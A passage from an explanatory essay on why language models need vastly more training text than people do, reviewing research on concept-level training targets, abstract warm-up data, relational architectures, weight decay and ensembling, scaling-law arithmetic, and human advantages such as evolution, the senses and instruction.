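In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2025) instead took their concepts from a trained language model, GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. For each position in the training text, they selected the features that most influenced GPT-2's prediction of the actual next token. They then trained a new, larger model to predict those features as well as the token. The new model compresses its predicted features into one vector and inserts it into the sequence after the current token's vector, so later layers can use both.

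In a run of 200 billion tokens, the model with 1.38 billion weights needed 21.5 per cent fewer tokens to perform about as well as an ordinary one. The researchers widened the ordinary model so that both had the same number of active weights. Among these experiments, this is the largest saving in tokens over an ordinary model of equal size.

The method required additional computation, however, because the inserted vectors double the length of the sequence in the later layers. The training collection, OpenWebText, contains roughly 9 billion tokens, so a run of 200 billion tokens repeats it more than 20 times. The model therefore needed fewer passes over the same documents, but this doesn't show that it could have learned from fewer documents. GPT-2 and the autoencoder had also needed their own training.

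To test whether any help from a trained model would have done as much, the researchers trained another model to imitate all of GPT-2's next-token probabilities. After 20 billion tokens, the perplexity of the 1.38-billion-weight models was 14.3 with ordinary training, 14.2 with imitation and 13.9 with the selected features. The features therefore gave a larger model some help that GPT-2's predictions did not. Since GPT-2 learned these features through next-token prediction, the result is also evidence that such training produces abstractions another model can reuse.

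### Words with a shared meaning

A simpler way to build abstraction into the training target is to accept several words as correct. If a sentence continues with "mother", the ordinary loss penalises a model for giving probability to "mom", although the meaning is the same. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) describes words for the same concept as competing for probability, and proposes that a model should first choose a concept and then a word for it.

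Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, tested a version of this idea on Llama-3-8B. They took about 8,000 sentences written after the model's release and found alternatives for the nouns, either in a dictionary-like database or by asking a language model. Some alternatives were supposed to be synonyms and others were more general terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". One of their methods replaces the usual loss with an average over the n acceptable words:

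loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | context)

As well as rewarding the right concept, this loss rewards the model for dividing probability equally among synonyms. Suppose a model gives "mother", "mom" and "mommy" a total probability of 0.9. If it divides the 0.9 equally, the loss is 1.7 bits. If it gives "mother" 0.8, "mom" 0.08 and "mommy" 0.02, the loss is 3.2 bits, although the total is the same. The model therefore also learns to ignore cues about which synonym fits, such as whether the text is a legal document or a birthday card. The loss −log Σ P(wᵢ | context) would avoid this because it depends only on the total probability.

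The researchers' other method keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the training data, adding copies of each sentence with the noun replaced. It produced the model with the lowest perplexity on every evaluation set.

Iyer and colleagues also report better scores on seven classification tests, but the evidence is weak. They trained 32 concept models (eight methods on four sets of text) and eight ordinary ones for comparison. Scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, ranged from 33 to 86 per cent between runs. With that much variation, the best of 32 runs will usually beat the best of eight even if the methods are equally good. The best concept model scored 85.7 per cent on GLUE and 71.8 per cent on detecting fake news, compared with 83.4 and 71.3 per cent for the best ordinary model. The researchers also started with a model that had finished its main training, so the experiment can't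 show how much text that training would have needed with a different target.

### Practising on a stack

Another approach keeps next-token prediction but changes what the model reads first. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) starts small models on warm-up exercises with no words in them. Each exercise lists operations on a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the stack contains A and C, and the model has to predict those contents. To do so, it must track a hidden state, as in Othello.

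The warm-up added about 1 per cent to the training tokens. After it, the model with 135 million weights trained on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text, and the model with 360 million weights trained on 7.2 billion. The researchers then trained each model on 20,000 questions from one of three tests that require several facts, and compared it with a model that had skipped the warm-up.

The largest gain was 3.9 F1 points, by the smaller model on a test called MuSiQue. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. The larger model improved on two of the three tests. Neither model became better at predicting ordinary text after the warm-up, and the larger one became slightly worse, so the loss alone would not have shown that the exercises helped.

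The gains came from questions in which one answer leads to the next, such as finding a song's performer and then the performer's spouse. Scores on questions that compare or combine separate facts did not consistently improve. MuSiQue prompts include the paragraphs with the necessary facts, so the warm-up helped the models reason from their prompt. The result doesn't show that they became better at combining facts stored in their weights, the task on which earlier experiments found the most serious failures.

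Several controls narrow down the cause. When the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, the models did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up. Keeping the stack but shuffling the final list preserved much of the benefit. On a simpler artificial task, shuffling the trained weights within each part of the network removed most of the advantage, so the warm-up did more than set the weights to useful sizes.

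Stack exercises helped most at the start of language training, helped less in the middle, and brought no average gain afterwards. Since the model could learn how a stack works on any of these schedules, the early exercises probably help by changing how it learns from the text that follows. The researchers still found an advantage after billions of tokens.

The comparison used equal amounts of ordinary text, so it shows better performance but doesn't show that the model needed less text. The clearest sign of more efficient learning comes from the artificial task, in which a small model has to follow up to four links in a chain. Models with the warm-up needed less practice to learn this later skill and were nearly perfect by the end, while models trained only on language still made errors with four links. Shinnick and colleagues cite other studies in which abstract data also made language training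 itself faster, and one that extended the benefits to models with 1.3 billion weights.

### Choosing the starting weights

Someone who knew exactly which assumptions help with language could build them directly into a network's starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) came close to this in *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks*. They started with a Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language before the learner sees any data. They then drew many artificial languages from this prior and had a network practise learning them, adjusting its starting weights until it could learn a new language quickly.

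The resulting network could learn formal patterns from few examples, as a Bayesian learner can, and could also learn some English syntax from natural sentences, which are too complicated for most Bayesian models. For the artificial patterns, it therefore needed less data per language. The practice languages don't count as text, but someone had to choose a prior that suited the languages the network would learn later. Practice can fail if the prior is wrong, as the queue exercises did in Shinnick and colleagues' experiments.

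### Building abstraction into the network

A network's design can also force it to abstract. Webb and colleagues (2024) call one such design principle the relational bottleneck. The network compares its inputs and passes only the results to later stages. For example, the later stages may receive the information that the first and third items match, but not what the items are.

The Abstractor, which Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, applies this principle to transformers. An ordinary attention head adds up information from the words it attends to, Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W. The Abstractor replaces the words with learned symbols that don't depend on them:

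output at *i* = Σ aᵢⱼ sⱼ

The attention weights aᵢⱼ still come from comparing the inputs. In a simple version, sⱼ stands for position *j*. At the third word of "dog cat dog", the first word matches, so the head outputs mostly s₁. It does the same for any other three words with that pattern. Llama's symbol abstraction heads do something similar, but Llama had to learn this from text.

Altabaa and colleagues found that the Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn tasks that depend only on relations, such as sorting, though these tasks suit its design. They also found that it improved learning on some mathematics problems. Ordinary text depends on particular words as well as relations, so a language model would need to combine the bottleneck with standard attention. Networks without the bottleneck can also learn variables if their training data are varied enough,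 so the bottleneck's main benefit would be to reduce the number of examples needed.

The hierarchical variable learner of Wu and colleagues is a non-neural model that stores recurring sequences as chunks, then groups chunks that appear in similar contexts into a variable. From "the dog ran" and "the cat ran", for example, it could form a variable X that covers "dog" and "cat", then store "the X ran" as a more abstract chunk. This is close to how the clustering method finds synonyms in the artificial language with hidden levels.

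On language data that included the BabyLM collection, the learner built a more efficient dictionary than standard compression methods such as Lempel-Ziv. This measures how compactly it can store text it has seen, not how much text it needs to predict new sentences well. In a memory experiment, people had to learn sequences containing variables and use those variables in later sequences. The probabilities the learner assigned to the sequences correlated with how long people took to recall them. Large language models were worse than people at transferring the variables.

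The last result supports the claim that language models fail to reuse abstractions, though it does little to explain why they need so much training text. It also contrasts with Llama 3.1's success on ABA and ABB problems. Those prompts put each example on its own line, which may make the variable much easier to find than in a continuous sequence.

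## Other explanations of the gap in learning efficiency

Building abstraction into training on ordinary text has cut the number of tokens needed by at most about half, and probably by less. On far smaller collections of text, researchers have achieved larger reductions with methods that don't explicitly target abstraction. People also have advantages that no training recipe provides, such as an inherited brain, a body, and other people who explain things to them. Each of these could explain part of the gap, some as alternatives to abstraction and others as ways of acquiring it.

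### More learning from the same text

Large models usually see most of their training text only once. Developers had little reason to extract more from each page as long as they could find fresh text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The study used 200 million tokens of web text, roughly as many words as a person takes in by adulthood.

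The obvious approach, training a larger model on the same text many times, eventually leads to overfitting. The model keeps getting better at predicting its training text but gets worse on new text. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues first tried stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

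new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient

The gradient measures how a change in the weight would affect the loss, η sets the size of the step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. The best λ for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With suitable settings for each size, larger models did better throughout the range tested.

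They then added ensembling. They trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. The table shows how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to do equally well.

| Recipe | Best models trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 | 2.29 |
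| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The figure of 3.75 comes from five models with 1.4 billion weights each. The better-known 5.17 comes from extending fitted curves to infinitely many models of infinite size. The researchers predict that the saving would stay about the same with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect their curves to be noisy. A single model with 300 million weights, trained partly on text that an ensemble of eight had written, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement, so the saving doesn't require running many models at once.

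In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) improved on an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens. The earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, with a modest amount of computation, and its loss rose with more. By adjusting the settings for each scale and adding ensembling, they brought the loss below 3.20, and it kept falling as they used more computation.

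Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report a 12.9-fold saving, also on 100 million tokens. They kept many copies of a model during training, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combined the copies' predictions. Their figure isn't comparable with 5.17 because it uses a different baseline. By their measure, an ordinary ensemble already gave a saving of about 10-fold.

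These results are strong evidence that the usual training recipe wastes text when text is scarce. But even a 12.9-fold saving would only reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 8,000-fold. The best recipes may also help less in ordinary training, where the model sees each passage once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduced a measure of overfitting by about 70 per cent, but made models worse when they saw the text only once.

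### Whether these methods favour simpler solutions

If weight decay and ensembling work by favouring general rules over memorised cases, they are ways of getting abstraction rather than alternatives to it. This idea has some theoretical support. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that a model's expected error on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the length of the model's shortest description. A flexible network biased towards compressible solutions should therefore generalise well.

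A simple rule isn't always the right one, however. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + n × extra bits per example

Here n is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible rule. In their experiments, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. It could use the digit's shape, its colour, or small watermarks. Only shape was reliable, because colour and watermarks could stop predicting the answer in new conditions. The numbers in the table are invented.

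| Rule | Description, in bits | Extra bits per example | Cost for 1,000 examples | Cost for 10,000 | Cost for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| Shape and memorised watermarks | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when it has 1,000 examples, shape when it has 10,000, and memorised watermarks when it has a million. The networks that Marty and colleagues trained switched between clues in the predicted order. A stronger preference for simplicity could therefore protect a model from memorising details or leave it with a crude shortcut, depending on how much data it has.

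Other researchers disagree about whether to strengthen or weaken the preference for simplicity. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) strengthened it by repeatedly training new networks on the outputs of old ones, and the networks got better at handling new combinations of familiar parts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes weakening it by repeating or rephrasing difficult examples, because a model that has found an easy cue may never learn the deeper one.

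*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay correlates with less overfitting and with internal representations that linear probes can separate more easily. Neither correlation shows that the model has learned a variable or category that it can use in new cases.

The argument is clearer for a related method, which hides random words in the input while the model still has to predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that adding this task to training with strong weight decay is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that it makes a network rely less on details peculiar to one passage and more on patterns that carry over to others. In actual language models, the gains were largest where the preceding text was unusual,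 such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts, which fits the theory. The effect on abilities is less certain, since the largest reported gain was from 45 to 55 per cent on a yes-or-no reading test, where guessing would score 50.

Ensembling seems to work differently, with part of the saving coming from variety among the networks rather than from simplicity. Kim and colleagues found that large ensembles did best when each member trained for longer with less weight decay, and so overfitted more. They cite a theory in which a single network tends to learn only one of several useful cues, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. Mandal and colleagues justify their method by appeal to an ideal learner that averages over all possible explanations and gives simpler ones more weight. In practice, though, they chose each copy's weight by testing on held-out text, and some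 copies received a large weight because they complemented the others, though they weren't the best on their own.

Running the tests for abstraction on these models would help settle the matter. If strong weight decay produces abstractions earlier, a model trained with it should handle new words or swapped roles better than an ordinary model trained on the same text, by more than we would expect from its lower loss alone.

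### Model size

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Patel guesses in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models usually learn more from the same text, so perhaps models need so much text simply because they are too small. The Chinchilla formula, named after Google DeepMind's model, gives a way to estimate how much size could help:

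L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. Raising N by 1 per cent and lowering D by 1 per cent therefore leaves the computation about the same. If a model already has the best balance of the two, this small change can't affect the loss either, which requires

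α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears, and the amount of text can fall to D′, where the data term alone equals the old sum of the two:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants A, B and E cancel out. The original Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a saving of 8.5 times. With the same α, any β between 0.2 and 0.37 gives a saving of about 7 to 10 times, so Patel's figure of about 10 is reasonable. Going from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion, rather than to infinity, would give a saving of about 4.5 times.

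This assumes that the original model had the best balance of weights and text. Many smaller models are trained on far more text than this balance calls for because they are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues give the usual Chinchilla ratio as 20 tokens per weight and say some models are now trained on 2,000. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount of text for its size, the same formula gives a saving of about 140 times. Part of the gap for small models therefore comes from a deliberate choice to train on more text, but 140 is still far below 100,000.

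The calculation also extends a fitted curve well beyond the models used to fit it. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly when text is scarce and models repeat it. Under the formula, extra weights lower the loss by the same amount however much text there is, but in their experiments extra weights helped less when there was less text. The formula may therefore overstate how much size can help a learner with a human amount of text. Kim and colleagues' limit of 5.17 already assumes models of unlimited size, so multiplying it by 8.5 would count the benefit of size twice.

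Making a model larger may be another way to get abstraction. *Requential Coding* (2026) compared models of different sizes after one pass through 2 billion tokens. The larger models predicted new text better, but they did not retain disproportionately more information about their training text, as they would have if they had improved by memorising. But size can also delay abstraction. Li and Webb's larger transformer relied on a statistical shortcut for longer than a much smaller one did.

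Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, offers a more speculative explanation based on both size and training recipe. He suggests that the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in large steps from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. Such a network would perform badly for a long time and memorise little, then reach an unusually general solution, which would explain why people forget so much and still generalise well. He proposes a test, training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, and rates the idea "unlikely" to be right.

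### What evolution could supply

According to Frank, evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or a brain structure that lets them acquire such knowledge quickly. If so, a network with the right starting assumptions should learn from far less text.

Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. It is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to store. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can't specify each connection separately, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

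The genome is too small to encode inherited weights, but it could still specify how to learn. Patel thinks that evolution probably found good settings and loss functions, and he mentions the view of Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, that the loss functions matter more. A learning rule can be short and still have a large effect. In the artificial language with hidden levels, changing the target from tokens to latents cut the text needed by a factor of 512 in one example, and a programmer could describe that change in a few lines.

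Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why a trained model still needs so many examples of each new skill, since its main training should already have given it what evolution gave people. But this assumes that evolution supplied something like training data. If it supplied a better learning rule instead, people would keep that advantage throughout their lives, and a model wouldn't gain it from more training with its existing rule.

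Small models can learn most of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, so the case for an inherited prior is weaker for grammar than for common sense. Even for common sense, the prior might work by supplying abstract categories or helping the child form them. An infant who already treats the world as made of objects has a very general category before hearing any words, and an inherited learning rule that favours reusable categories would produce more of them.

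### The senses, action and other people

Children see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Frank suggests that this helps them build theories of the world and attach words to those theories. A child who has handled cups already groups them, and only has to learn which word goes with the group. A language model has to work out both the group and the word from text. If so, the senses would be a source of abstractions, and the data they add would reduce the amount of text a child needs.

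People also learn from sensory experience, which Patel estimates adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A leading model trains on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, so counting this experience would reduce the gap to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The comparison is very rough, because there is no standard way to divide vision into tokens, and a second of looking at a wall teaches much less than a sentence in a textbook.

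If the senses were the main explanation, people without sight or hearing should need much more language to reach the same level of understanding. Patel says blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and concludes that sensory data don't make people smart. He also says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. He cites no studies for these claims and doesn't estimate how much signing these deaf people see, which could be a great deal in a family that signs.

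His argument is good evidence that no single sense is essential. It doesn't show that people could learn without any senses, because a blind child can still learn about cups by holding them and a deaf child by watching. Both children can also drop a cup to find out whether it will break, whereas a model in its main training can't test a guess or choose what to read next.

Frank also proposes that the way people talk with children could help explain the gap. Adults simplify their speech, and much of what a child hears comes from conversations with the child, so it concerns things that matter at that moment and responds to what the child has just said. As evidence, Frank points to training with human feedback, which he thinks probably explains why products such as ChatGPT respond well in conversation. But developers add that training after training the model on an enormous amount of text, so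 its success doesn't show that interaction can replace the text.

Training on conversations with children is a more direct test. Feng and colleagues' small models learned little from family conversations beyond some grammar, so the simpler language alone was not enough, at least in such small amounts. The test was incomplete, however, because the models only read the conversations and couldn't ask questions or see what people were pointing at. In 2023, the available recordings with both images and language contained even less data than the transcripts, so Frank suggested generating such data artificially.

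### Learning from an explanation

People can also learn a rule from an explanation, which may save them hundreds of examples. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, taught 271 adults with little or no experience of Sudoku to solve a simplified version. Each puzzle had one marked cell in a highlighted row or column. One digit could go only in that cell, because the same digit elsewhere in the grid ruled out every other empty cell in the row or column.

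A short tutorial explained one example without stating a general rule. Participants then practised on 25 similar puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake. They then took a test of 64 puzzles, some with new digits, new positions, or a column instead of a row.

Only 88 people learned to solve the puzzles reliably during practice, but the researchers estimate that 32 per cent of them used a successful method from the first practice puzzle and 93 per cent by the tenth. New digits made no difference to their results. When the puzzle switched between rows and columns, they were briefly slower and made slightly more mistakes, but were still about 85 per cent accurate.

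For comparison, Nam and McClelland trained a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same kinds of practice puzzle:

| Learner | Different puzzles needed | Puzzles in new positions | Puzzles with new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful participants | a tutorial and up to 10 puzzles | solved | solved |
| Sudoku network | 300 | solved | failed all |
| The same network, built to treat all digits alike | 25 | solved | solved |

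Building in one abstraction, that all digits play the same role, cut the number of different puzzles the network needed by a factor of 12. This is some of the most direct evidence that abstraction reduces the data needed for learning. But the improved network still needed far more practice than people did, with about 40,000 presentations of its 25 puzzles in total.

Nam and McClelland think people learn quickly from explanations because they have spent years learning how to use them. Most of the successful participants could describe a valid method in words. Forty people had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school, and none of them were among the 88. This is only a correlation, since people who take those courses may differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that fast learning depends on slow learning beforehand. The high failure rate shows that a short explanation isn't enough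 for everyone.

Instruction therefore passes on abstractions, but it works only if the learner already has the concepts in the explanation. The Sudoku network couldn't read, so it couldn't benefit from the tutorial. Today's language models can follow instructions in a prompt, as they did with the invented languages, but they learned to do so from far more text than the participants had ever seen. A better comparison would be to give the same tutorial to a model trained on about as much text as a person encounters, and measure how much the tutorial reduces the number of practice puzzles the model needs.
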